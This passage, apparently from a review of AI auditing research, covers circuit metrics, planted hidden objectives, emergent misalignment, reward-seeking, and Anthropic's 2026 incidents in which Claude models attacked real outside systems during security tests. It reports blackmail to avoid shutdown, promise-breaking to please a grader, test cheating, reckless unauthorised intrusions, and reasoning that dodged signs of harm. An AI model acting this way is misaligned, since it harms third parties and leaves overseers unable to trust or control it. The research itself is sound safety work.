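| Completeness | How much of the behaviour does the explanation cover? | Share of prompts on which intervening on the circuit has a meaningful effect |
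| Stability | Does the result survive changes that should not matter? | Agreement across random seeds, settings and paraphrases |
| Causal validity | Is the circuit necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour? | Performance without the circuit, and with only the circuit |
| Human interpretability | Does the explanation help people? | Improvement in how well people predict the model's behaviour |

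If P is the model's normal performance, the measures of necessity and sufficiency are

necessity = 1 − (performance with the circuit ablated) / P,

sufficiency = (performance with everything else ablated) / P.

By this definition, the names circuit has a sufficiency of 0.87. The main name movers have a necessity of only about 0.05. Knocking all of them out lowered the score difference by just 5%, because the backup heads replaced them.

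Barez and colleagues recommend comparing each score with that of a random set of components of the same size. They admit that any threshold for success is somewhat arbitrary and that testing all five dimensions may be impractical for large studies. None of the five directly tests whether an explanation is unique, but a stability test can show that it isn't. If two runs of the same method produce different circuits that are both faithful, the auditor can rule out uniqueness without listing every circuit.

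### Circuits for safety-relevant behaviour in large models

As of late 2026, the evidence for circuits behind refusal, deception or evasion of oversight in large models is much weaker than the evidence for the names circuit. The experiments on refusal and evaluation awareness described earlier found directions that affect behaviour, but did not establish which components write those directions, which read them, or what happens in between.

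In their survey, Barez and colleagues say it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods are adequate for the serious failures that behavioural methods handle poorly. They also say that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once. They report that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour, but give no source for that figure. Components outside the main circuit may handle unusual cases.

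Model size is part of the difficulty. When Wang and colleagues did a preliminary analysis of GPT-2 medium, the next size up from GPT-2 small, some of the heads that directly affected the output did not attend to the names, which suggests a more complicated mechanism even at that size. Newer methods can find circuits for individual prompts written in ordinary language. This could help an auditor investigate a single incident, but the relevant computation may vary a lot between prompts.

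Some researchers instead train models whose circuits are easier to find. In a weight-sparse transformer, training forces most of the weights to be exactly zero. The resulting circuits are much smaller, and ablation experiments have confirmed that they are necessary and sufficient for the behaviours studied. But these models take more compute to train, perform worse than ordinary models of the same size and become hard to interpret beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They are also of little direct help in auditing an agent that is already deployed.

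For that agent, a realistic circuit study would begin with a single token, such as the first word of the delete command. The auditor could look for components that raise the token's probability, test the connections between them and check whether the same path appears in other runs that end in a deletion. Even if this worked, the agent might have decided to delete the monitor many steps earlier, when it wrote its plan. The circuit would then explain only how the agent carried out the plan. To explain the decision, the auditor would have to repeat the work at the point where the plan first appeared.

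## Tracing behaviour to training, and checking methods on planted behaviours

Even a complete circuit for the agent's plan would not explain why training produced that circuit. A deadline in the instructions might lead the agent to delete a monitor in a particular run because training tasks that rewarded speed made it sensitive to deadlines. Removing the deadline would prevent that one deletion, but changing the training might prevent deletions under any kind of time pressure.

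Experiments on a finished model can't show why training produced a particular mechanism. In the two-unit network described earlier, ablation shows that the output depends on unit a. But a and b both copy the coin, so training could have connected the output to either, and the random initial weights may have determined which. To find out, someone would have to train the network again.

### Training matched models

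A training experiment resembles a drug trial in which the patients are training runs:

1. The developer picks one factor to vary, such as a source of data, a reward or a belief.
2. Starting from the same model, the developer trains one group of models with the factor and another without it. If the factor is a dataset, the second group gets neutral data of the same size, so that both groups train for equally long.
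3. The developer repeats each kind of run with several random seeds, which determine things like the order of the training data.
4. The developer compares the two groups on tasks that neither group trained on.

The seeds matter because two runs on the same data can produce models that behave differently. Suppose a developer trains three coding agents with the speed tasks and three without, and all three agents in the first group delete monitors more often than any in the second. If the speed tasks had no effect, the chance of this result would be 1 in 20, because there are 20 ways to choose three agents out of six. With four agents in each group, it would be 1 in 70. Running each agent on thousands more tasks would not lower these chances, because it would only measure the same agents more precisely.

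Adding the speed tasks to the training of a model that has never seen them tests whether they are sufficient to produce the deletions, and training on the full data without them tests whether they are necessary. Either result may depend on the rest of training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained models on documents about a "spec", a statement of how the developer wants its model to behave, before the usual alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could adopt different values if the earlier documents described different specs, in which case neither stage of training would be the sole cause.

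Repeating the full training of a leading model six times would be very expensive, so researchers use substitutes. Small models are cheap to train in large numbers but may learn different things from the same data. Checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, show when a behaviour appeared. But many things change between one checkpoint and the next, so comparing them is closer to observation than to an experiment. The most common substitute is a short fine-tuning run, in which researchers train a finished model a little further on the suspect data. This can show that the data could produce a behaviour, but not that it did so in the original training, where it was mixed with much other data.

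### Bad advice and the "toxic persona"

A short fine-tuning run is enough to cause emergent misalignment, so researchers can study it with matched models. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and had GPT-4o write correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They then fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers with three random seeds. They also made matching sets of secure and insecure code.

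Every set of wrong answers made the model misbehave on unrelated questions, and none of the correct sets did. A model trained on wrong car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money. The training sets within a subject differed mainly in whether the answers were right, so these results are strong evidence that the wrong answers caused the misbehaviour.

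To find out what had changed inside the model, the researchers compared its activations before and after fine-tuning:

1. They ran both versions on 44 test questions and used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into 2.1 million features.
2. They ranked the features by how much their average activation had risen and kept the top 1,000.
3. They steered the model along each of these and selected the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.
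4. They read the texts that activated those ten features most.

The most influential feature, which the researchers call the "toxic persona", responds to speech by morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and subtracting it suppressed misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of character during its original training, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthened the characters who would give them.

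The training runs show that training on wrong answers increases both the feature's activation and the misbehaviour, and steering shows that changing the feature can change the misbehaviour. It is less certain how much of the training's effect passes through this feature. Steering along different features produced different mixtures of misbehaviour, none of which matched the mixture in any fine-tuned model, so the toxic persona feature is probably only part of the mechanism.

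Later studies support parts of this account. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models and raised the rate of misaligned answers to as much as 62% by steering along one of them. They traced the features to web documents about villains and domination. This origin is plausible, but confirming it would require retraining a model without such documents. Another weakness is that a feature chosen by studying misaligned models may be a result of the misalignment. To address this, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies persona directions before training any misaligned model, then tests them against random directions.

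*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) offers a rival explanation, in which harmful fine-tuning damages the model's ability to keep different characters apart. To distinguish the two explanations, it proposes fine-tuning a model on harmful data while also training it to keep answering questionnaires in character as it did before. If the model still became misaligned, the damage would not be needed to explain the misalignment.

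The toxic persona feature may be useful as a warning sign even if the explanation is incomplete. When Wang and colleagues at OpenAI mixed wrong answers with correct ones, misalignment appeared once wrong answers made up 25% of the health data or 75% of the code. The feature was already more active at 5%. Fine-tuning on 120 examples of secure code then reduced the misalignment to 0.1%, and this required no knowledge of the feature. The researchers acknowledge that this was an easy case for an audit because they already knew what the misbehaviour was, could reproduce it at will, and were looking for the effects of a brief, narrow training run.

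### Opposed beliefs about what the grader wants

During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's outputs. A model that optimises for the grader's approval and one that follows its developer's intent behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two by changing models' beliefs about the grader.

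The researchers fine-tuned the model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts that present the grader's preferences as fact. They did not state the preferences in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve the statement or recognise a test. The documents describe what the grader rewards but never show an AI acting on this information, so the model has no example of the behaviour to copy.

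In early trials, the researchers changed beliefs about only one party, and the results were ambiguous. If a model learns that the grader likes a certain coding style, it may infer that users like it too and adopt it for their sake. The researchers therefore trained two copies of each model on opposite claims. In one, the grader prefers style f and the developer prefers the alternative, and in the other their preferences are swapped. If R is the share of responses that use f, the measure is

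gap = R(grader prefers f, developer does not) − R(developer prefers f, grader does not).

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

They first checked the method on three models that they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the gap favoured the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, it slightly favoured the grader over users, even in the model trained to please users. The researchers attributed this to weak training of that model, which had initially favoured the grader. This explanation is plausible, but it means the sign of a gap is less reliable than a change in its size.

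They then applied the method to four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They fine-tuned each checkpoint 36 times, once for every combination of three coding styles, six pairs of parties and two opposite sets of claims. The gaps in favour of the grader grew as training went on, while the gaps between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that later checkpoints just absorbed the documents better, since that should have widened all the gaps.

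The clearest result concerns honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but can finish its work only by breaking the promise. The documents claimed either that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, or the reverse. The model broke its promise at these rates:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
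|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Within each row, the two models differ only in the documents they were trained on, so the beliefs almost certainly caused the difference. The comparison between rows shows that the model became more sensitive to the grader during training, but it is weaker evidence because there was only one run and no matched run without reinforcement learning. The error bars reflect the number of responses, not variation between fine-tuning runs. Agreement across the three coding styles partly makes up for the lack of repeated seeds.

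Højmark and colleagues also compared models with and without training that taught them to cheat on coding tests. The average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, but only from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5. This is more direct evidence that such training can make a model favour its grader more, though the size of the effect depends on the model or the details of training.

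A small gap is harder to interpret than a large one. The researchers had to revise their documents many times before models reliably acted on them, so a small gap might mean only that the model did not recall the new belief when it was relevant.

### Which alignment training carries over

In 2025, Anthropic found that its Claude 4 models would sometimes blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) considers three possible causes. The alignment training might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, the behaviour might have spread from other parts of training, or the alignment training might have left a gap, so that the model fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous AI.

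The researchers concluded that the misbehaviour was largely due to a gap in Claude 4's alignment training, nearly all of which consisted of chat without the tools that the model could use in the blackmail scenario. Claude Sonnet 4 also behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, as if it had partly left behind the character that alignment training had taught it. Further training on stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the misbehaviour, even though the stories were not about blackmail.

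The success of the stories is weaker evidence than it may appear, because a remedy can work without reversing the cause, as when aspirin relieves a headache. Kutasov and colleagues also argue against the other two explanations on the grounds that alignment kept improving during reinforcement learning. But their runs used only tasks meant to make the model harmless, so they provide little evidence about whether training on coding or other skills contributed. Retraining without the suspect tasks would be a more direct test.

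The experiments are more convincing about which remedies work. The researchers fine-tuned copies of Sonnet 4 on different data and measured how often each one misbehaved, averaged over three scenarios (blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime):

| Fine-tuning data | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the AI behaves well (about 30 million tokens) | 15% |
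| Similar scenarios in which it also explains its ethical reasons (about 30 million tokens) | 3% |
| More of the same (about 85 million tokens) | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas (3 million tokens) | 1% |

The advice data did as well as a dataset 28 times its size, even though the user faces the dilemma in these examples and the AI only gives advice. Much of the benefit came from having Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without the rewriting, the rate was 19%.

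A low score on these scenarios is weaker evidence of good behaviour if the developer has trained the model on very similar ones. Kutasov and colleagues therefore also ran a broader automated assessment, on which the model trained on advice did best overall. Similarly, among released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on scenarios like the tests, almost never resorted to blackmail but misbehaved far more often than the later Opus 4.5 in very different situations.

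In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In smaller models, the benefit of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. These results are good evidence about the effects of training data but much weaker evidence about mechanisms, because Kutasov and colleagues do not fully understand why some of these methods work.

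### The auditing game

Kutasov and colleagues could not look up the real reason for the blackmail. This is usually the case with natural behaviours, and it makes investigative methods hard to evaluate because a convincing wrong answer could go unnoticed. Researchers get around this by planting a behaviour in a model and checking whether investigators who have not been told what it is can find it. They often call these models "model organisms", after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of people.

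In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Anthropic, March 2025), Marks and colleagues trained a language model to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, even when users would dislike the result. Reward models predict how highly people would rate a response, and so provide feedback during training. Four teams then investigated the language model without knowing what it had been trained to do.

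*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the hidden objective. All three could study the model's weights and its training data, while the unsuccessful team could only send prompts and read the replies. Sparse autoencoders were among the techniques that helped. But because the successful teams had both kinds of access, it is unclear from the game how much access to the weights helped. Someone searching the training data may find documents about reward models without examining any activations. Four teams are also too few to rule out differences in skill or luck, and a team cannot repeat the game once it knows the answer.

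### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, so that they could run such games many times. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a secret preference for Russia's interests and invented citations. They planted each behaviour with either example conversations or documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, either with good examples alone or by also penalising confessions. These combinations gave 56 models.

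The investigator could always chat with the model, and in most tests it had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end and succeeded if any of them was right. With 16 attempts on each model, the success rates were:

| Tool | Success |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text with no chat format, in bulk | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, in bulk | 53.2% |
| Continuing from a set opening, in bulk | 51.6% |
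| The same three methods, one prompt at a time | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

"In bulk" means another AI model wrote up to 100 varied prompts and the investigator saw all the results. None of the three best tools needs access to activations, although ordinary chat services may not allow all three.

Tools that read or changed activations helped only on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and whose training did not penalise confessions. On these models, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained with the penalty, they lowered it by three to four points. On the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and were trained with the penalty, no tool of any kind added more than 2.1 points to the result from chat alone.

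A tool could make an investigator worse by distracting it. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they did not have, and the investigator pursued these false leads. In other cases the investigator failed to use a good clue from a tool. One model cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. A sparse autoencoder feature pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked generic questions about coding and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap, and a more capable investigator might narrow it.

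### When asking the model is enough

If a model will reveal its behaviour when someone asks, an interpretability tool can appear to work even if it adds nothing. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, in *Pando*, call this the elicitation confounder. Let D be the examples of a model's behaviour that an investigator has seen, V the model's own explanation and W the output of a tool. The investigator has to predict the model's decision Y on a new input X. If A is the best accuracy anyone could achieve with the given information, then

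0 ≤ A(D, V, W) − A(D, V) ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X)).

The quantity I measures how much information the tool gives about the decision beyond what the investigator could work out from the other evidence. If I is 0.02 nats, the tool can add at most 10 percentage points, and if I is zero, it can add nothing. These limits apply to a perfect investigator, whereas a real one can do worse with a tool than without it, as in AuditBench.

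Zhong and colleagues controlled V by training 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions with a hidden rule. For example, a model might approve a car purchase based on three of ten details about the car. Some models learned to explain their rule correctly, some learned no explanation, and some learned to cite details that played no part in it. An AI investigator saw ten decisions by each model and the output of at most one tool, then predicted 90 further decisions. These are the average accuracies:

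| Information beyond the ten decisions | No explanation trained | Correct explanation | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Gradient | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

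Asking the model to explain its decision worked best when its explanation was correct. Otherwise, the best methods were the gradient, which measures how much a small change to each detail would alter the decision, and relevance patching, a related method that assigns credit for the decision by working backwards through the network. The other methods made little difference.

The reason resembles the difference between information that can be decoded from a model and information that the model uses. The logit lens translates activations from the middle of the network into likely words. Its scores depended mostly on the detail being tested, such as colour or price, and hardly at all on whether that detail affected the decision. With relevance patching, whether a detail belonged to the rule explained more than half of the variation in scores.

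Even the successful tools had a modest effect. A simple program, given only the ten decisions and the fact that the hidden rule was a decision tree, scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three conditions. This was about as good as the gradient and, when explanations were misleading, almost as good as relevance patching. Knowing what kind of rule to look for therefore helped nearly as much as access to the network. The tools were better at identifying which details mattered than at recovering exact thresholds, so they may be more useful in an audit than their accuracy suggests.

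### Are planted behaviours realistic?

The main objection to all these tests is that planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones. Minder and colleagues found that narrow training leaves conspicuous traces in a model's activations. AuditBench appears to contain an example, a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. When the investigator had the model generate many user messages, some were from users who said they worked at Anthropic, which revealed the behaviour. The tool had exposed the training data, and a natural behaviour might not come from such a concentrated set of data.

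Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the method of planting a behaviour affects its detection. They used seven methods to train 61 small models, each to have one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. Within each family of models, they adjusted the training so that the quirk appeared about equally often. Detection by four interpretability tools still varied greatly with the training method, and no simple ranking of training methods held for every quirk and tool. Quirks were often harder to detect when the researchers had mixed them into a normal stage of training instead of adding them afterwards. They were generally much harder to detect in a further 96 models that had learned them by imitating other models' responses. A tool's score on one set of planted models is therefore a poor guide to its score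 on another.

Planting can also make a behaviour harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined models from Pando and found that training had damaged their general abilities. On a scale where 100% means no change from the original model, their chat quality was about 86% and the naturalness of their reasoning about 47%. They then retrained 80 of the models with a gentler method that uses pairs of better and worse responses. The logit lens improved most on the models that regained the most general knowledge and chat ability. Among 19 models from *The Model Organism Lottery*, the logit lens also worked better on those with more general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). These correlations don't prove that damage hides a behaviour, because the training method could have separately affected the models' abilities and how well the logit lens works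 on them.

This complicates a common defence of planted behaviours. Zhong and colleagues, among others, argue that failures are informative even in artificial models, because a tool that does poorly in a simple, favourable setting is unlikely to succeed in a real audit. That is reasonable only if the planted behaviour is the easier case. If training has damaged the model, a tool might fail on it but work on an undamaged one.

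Researchers can reduce these problems by building better test models. Wang, Bau and Wallace recommend checking a model's knowledge, chat quality, reasoning and activations as well as how often the planted behaviour appears. They also propose blending the trained weights with the original ones,

W = (1 − q) W_original + q W_trained,

where q is a number between 0 and 1. A lower q restores more of the original model's abilities but weakens the behaviour, so researchers have to find a value that preserves enough of both. AuditBench takes another approach by planting each behaviour in several ways, which at least shows when a tool's success depends on the method.

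Researchers can also test methods on behaviours that nobody demonstrated to the model. Højmark and colleagues examined test-cheating models from Redwood Research, which had rewarded the models for passing coding tests and let them discover how to cheat. CHIVE, on which interpretability tools gave no benefit, goes further by using odd behaviours that arose naturally. Such collections are more realistic, but they contain only behaviours that someone has already noticed and can reproduce.

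All 56 AuditBench models have a planted behaviour, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often an investigator would report one in a model that has none. Before relying on a tool to explain the coding agent's deletions, an auditor could use more than one training method to plant different motives for deleting the monitor in several copies of the agent, and leave other copies unaltered. If the tool reported a wish to avoid oversight in the copies trained only to save time, the same report about the real agent would be very weak evidence.

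## A worked investigation: Anthropic's 2026 cybersecurity incidents

Investigators of a real incident have no planted answer to check their conclusions against. Anthropic faced this problem in July 2026, when it discovered that Claude models had broken into outside organisations' systems during safety tests. It published an explanation within a week, then ran experiments on the transcripts and withdrew part of that explanation in September.

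The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The prompts told each model that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. No prompt specified which systems were off limits. Anthropic studied three incidents closely:

- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on a public software registry. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
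- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, in four separate runs.
- An internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, broke into an unrelated organisation's system and stopped after recognising that it belonged to a real company.

In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident that its first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed. It involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic has examined this incident less thoroughly than the first three.

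### The claim about belief

Anthropic's July 30 account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), stated that Mythos 5 believed the software registry was part of the simulation. It called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The main evidence was the models' written reasoning, in which Mythos 5 regularly described the real internet as simulated.

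This inference goes from what the model wrote to what it believed, and from that belief to its actions, and either step could be wrong. Apart from an honest mistake, at least three explanations fit the same text. The model's reasoning may have been biased towards whatever conclusion let it continue. It may have represented the systems as real while writing that they were simulated. Or it may have been indifferent, and would have acted the same way whatever it believed. More than one of these explanations could be true.

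By August 31, Anthropic had changed its emphasis. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) names motivated reasoning and recklessness as likely alignment failures, but leaves open whether the models knowingly disregarded signs that the systems were real. The full report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), followed on September 9. In it, Anthropic writes that it should not have made such strong claims about belief "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

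### Reading the reasoning again

Mythos 5's run lasted 1,881 actions. Anthropic classified how the model's reasoning treated incoming evidence. The model described the evidence as part of the simulation in 72% of cases and did not address whether it was real in 27%. It clearly recognised a sign of the real internet in only three cases, or about 1%.

One of those cases came shortly after the model had decided to publish the package. It noted that the registry's bot protection looked like the real internet. In its next piece of reasoning, it wrote that publishing the package on the real registry would be a real attack and "NOT okay", then concluded that it was probably in a simulation. According to the July account, one of its reasons was that the systems gave the year as 2026, which was correct.

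The transcript shows that Mythos 5 had considered the possibility of real harm and could state why it mattered. The model never systematically tested whether the internet was real, and five times it wrote that its next step would work either way. It made none of those remarks while considering a harmful action, so they are weak evidence that it was indifferent to harm. The whole transcript is consistent with an honest but careless mistake.

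### Asking the model, with different audiences

Anthropic next cut off the transcript at many points, inserted a question from a human and collected the model's answers. Just after Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged a possible effect on real systems in up to about 88% of answers. The rate fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published it, around action 1,400.

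Acknowledgements fell unevenly. Long runs exceed the amount of text a model can process at once, so the software periodically replaces the earlier transcript with a summary, a step called compaction. Acknowledgements dropped to nearly zero after the first compaction and jumped to about 40% after the second. The answers evidently depended on the text in the model's context and may not have reflected a stable belief.

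Acknowledgements also depended on the stated audience, rising from 13% to 27% when Anthropic described the question as a private note that the operators would not read. This suggests that the model was less candid with operators, but the words "private note" might also have led it to speculate or to infer that there was something to confess. The rates were 13% immediately after dangerous actions and 17% immediately after harmless ones, a difference too small to add much evidence.

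When Mythos 5 admitted some chance of harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, the model backed away from the admission and asserted that the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or scaled back its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it first put the probability that its target was real at 5%, then called this "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1–2% or less.

A model could give two such contradictory answers because it sincerely revised an estimate, or because it produced each answer afresh without a settled belief to report. The contradiction alone therefore does not establish Anthropic's claim that at least one answer cannot be an honest report of the model's beliefs. But the model received no new evidence during questioning that the environment was simulated, so the direction of its revisions is still evidence of biased reasoning.

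### Showing the evidence to fresh instances

To test more directly whether Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence, Anthropic showed separate instances of the model each tool output from the run (the text returned after an action) without the preceding context. These instances judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system.

The 79% is not directly comparable with the 1% from the transcript, because the fresh instances had to answer a question that the original model often ignored. But this explains little of the gap. Even among cases where the original model took a position in its reasoning, it treated under 2% as evidence of a real system. The test shows that Mythos 5 could read these signs and that the context changed its interpretation.

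Some change would have been reasonable. By Bayes' rule,

odds of real after the evidence = odds of real before × p(evidence | real) / p(evidence | simulated).

The prompt had denied internet access, so the model had reason to start with low odds. The designer of a good simulation would also try to make its outputs look real, which brings the last fraction close to 1. A fresh instance given no information about an exercise had no reason to allow for this. Giving fresh instances the original prompt along with each output would help separate a justified prior from a bias that built up during the run.

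### Editing the evidence

The strongest experiments changed the transcript. Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 at action 58, when it was exploring what it could reach, and at action 67, when it was about to commit to publishing the package. It made the preceding output look more real or more artificial, for example by altering certificate information, and then let the model continue for five turns. The results at action 67 were approximately:

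| Evidence added | Model writes that the target may be real | Model acts outside the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 45% |
| Signs of a real system | 88% | 45% |
| Signs of a simulation | Almost never | 45% |

At action 58, the model acted outside the sandbox (the isolated environment meant to contain it) at a higher rate, between 74% and 89%, and the rate again did not clearly depend on the evidence. Some runs included remarks such as "proceeding regardless".

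This result counts most against the July account. If Mythos 5 had acted only because it thought the target was simulated, making it doubt this should have reduced the actions. Over this range of evidence, what the model wrote about whether the target was real resembles unit b in the two-unit network described earlier, which varies with the facts but does not drive the output.

The result is consistent with the model being sincere but reckless. When it wrote that a target might be real, it may still have thought this very unlikely and accepted the risk. After the edited runs, Anthropic asked the model whether its actions might affect real people or systems. The model acknowledged that they might only 17% of the time with signs of a real system, compared with 10% with no added evidence and 3% with signs of a simulation. The error bars on the first two figures overlap.

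The model's behaviour did change after one further edit, in which Anthropic added a line to a tool output stating that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica. With that line in place, the model never tried to publish the package by the original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do it. Its belief about whether the environment was real therefore had some influence on its actions, but only once the evidence left almost no room for doubt. The line could also have warned the model that someone had noticed the problem.

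Anthropic then tested whether Mythos 5 continued mainly because it was already on that course. Anthropic inserted a user message at different points before a harmful action. The message restricted the exercise to the systems named in the task. The model stopped in 90% of runs when the message came immediately before the action, 55% when one turn separated them, 45% with two turns and 40% with three. Without the message, it stopped in 0% of runs.

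Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and found the same pattern in the other two incidents. But any instruction might have less effect as more text follows it. An investigator could distinguish the two explanations by filling the gap with neutral turns instead of the model's own activity. All these experiments also keep the earlier part of the transcript, so the rates apply to a model that has already behaved badly.

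AISI obtained a starker result from a separate incident, in which the evaluators had deliberately allowed internet access and Mythos 5 targeted the maintainer of a real software project. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) edited the compaction summary to suggest or state that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test, then resumed the task in a simulation. After about four edits, the model usually agreed, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, but even with 16 edits it still attacked in every sample.

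Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced this to three of 25 samples (95% confidence interval roughly 3% to 31%). It worked less well than Anthropic's single line, perhaps partly because AISI put the information in a summary of earlier work, whereas Anthropic put its line in the most recent output. The model also noticed contradictions within the edited summary and may not have trusted all of it.

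### Looking at activations

Anthropic also used two tools to look for signs that Mythos 5's internal state differed from what it wrote. Natural-language autoencoders describe activations in words, and the template lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a particular word.

At 234 actions, the model explicitly called the environment simulated. In 44 of these (19%), the autoencoder's description indicated that something was real, even though the surrounding text contained no such language. The template lens registered words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of token positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in matched sentences.

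A third analysis covered 2,430 follow-up answers in which the model called its actions harmless and its environment simulated. Anthropic counted an answer as showing rationalisation only if descriptions of at least ten tokens mentioned it in at least three of five repeated readings. By this standard, 103 answers (4%) showed rationalisation.

Anthropic calls these results inconclusive on their own and only weak evidence that the model's statements did not fully reflect its internal state. This caution is justified because an autoencoder can invent details, and a description such as "building a justification for continuing" may only summarise an answer that argues for continuing. Similarly, a description that a web page is real may reflect the page's content even if the model had no doubts about the simulation.

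In the corresponding analysis of the internal research model, ten of 210 answers in which it continued its task showed rationalisation, while answers in which it accepted that the target was real and stopped showed no reliable signal. However, the two groups of answers also contain different arguments, so the benign explanation remains possible here too. None of these analyses altered the activations to see whether the behaviour changed. Their results are compatible with concealed knowledge, but they don't show that Mythos 5 had such knowledge or that it affected the model's behaviour.

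### A different cause in Opus 4.7

The same behaviour had a different explanation in Opus 4.7, which recognised in its reasoning that its target was real. When asked follow-up questions, it called the target a real operating company 89% of the time, but also claimed to be authorised to access the system 75% of the time. On average, it gave a 47% probability that the company had an arrangement with the organisers of the exercise.

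If the model attacked because it assumed it had permission, further evidence that the company was real should make little difference, while evidence against permission should matter. Anthropic added a domain registration record showing an established business, a banner on the company's system stating that access was not permitted, or a note in the user's turn prohibiting access:

| Edit | Only reads pages or data | Also writes data, scans or tries to bypass a login | Any action |
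|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | 20.8% | 69% |
| Registration record | 50.0% | 16.7% | 67% |
| Banner | 20.8% | 2.1% | 23% |
| Note from the user | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These percentages are all consistent with 48 runs of each version. If there were 48 runs of each, the banner lowered the rate of action by about 46 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 28 to 64.

The banner is the most informative edit, because obedience to the user could explain the note's effect. The pattern supports Anthropic's conclusion that the behaviour depended more on authorisation than on realism. A rival explanation is that the model responds to any prohibition, whether or not it previously thought it had permission. The model questioned ownership or authorisation unprompted in only 1.5% of reruns. When asked who had granted permission, it acknowledged every time that its actions were not authorised.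 Its earlier answers may therefore have reflected an assumption it had never examined, or one it made up when asked.

A sufficiently explicit warning that the target is real might be enough to prevent such incidents with some models. But Opus 4.7 had already identified the target as real, so it needed instructions on what it was allowed to access or change.

### One good outcome, replayed

In July, Anthropic was cautiously encouraged that the internal research model, the newest of the three, had stopped on its own. The company suggested that more advanced models might respond more appropriately, but noted that it had not run a controlled comparison.

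When Anthropic restarted that model at the point where it had recognised a real company, the model backed away within ten actions in 5.5% of runs. This rate fell to zero when the company name was fictitious and rose to 100% when the model's reasoning began with a statement that the situation was real. A neutral opening gave 14%. Recognising a real target therefore helped cause the model to back away, but backing away was unusual.

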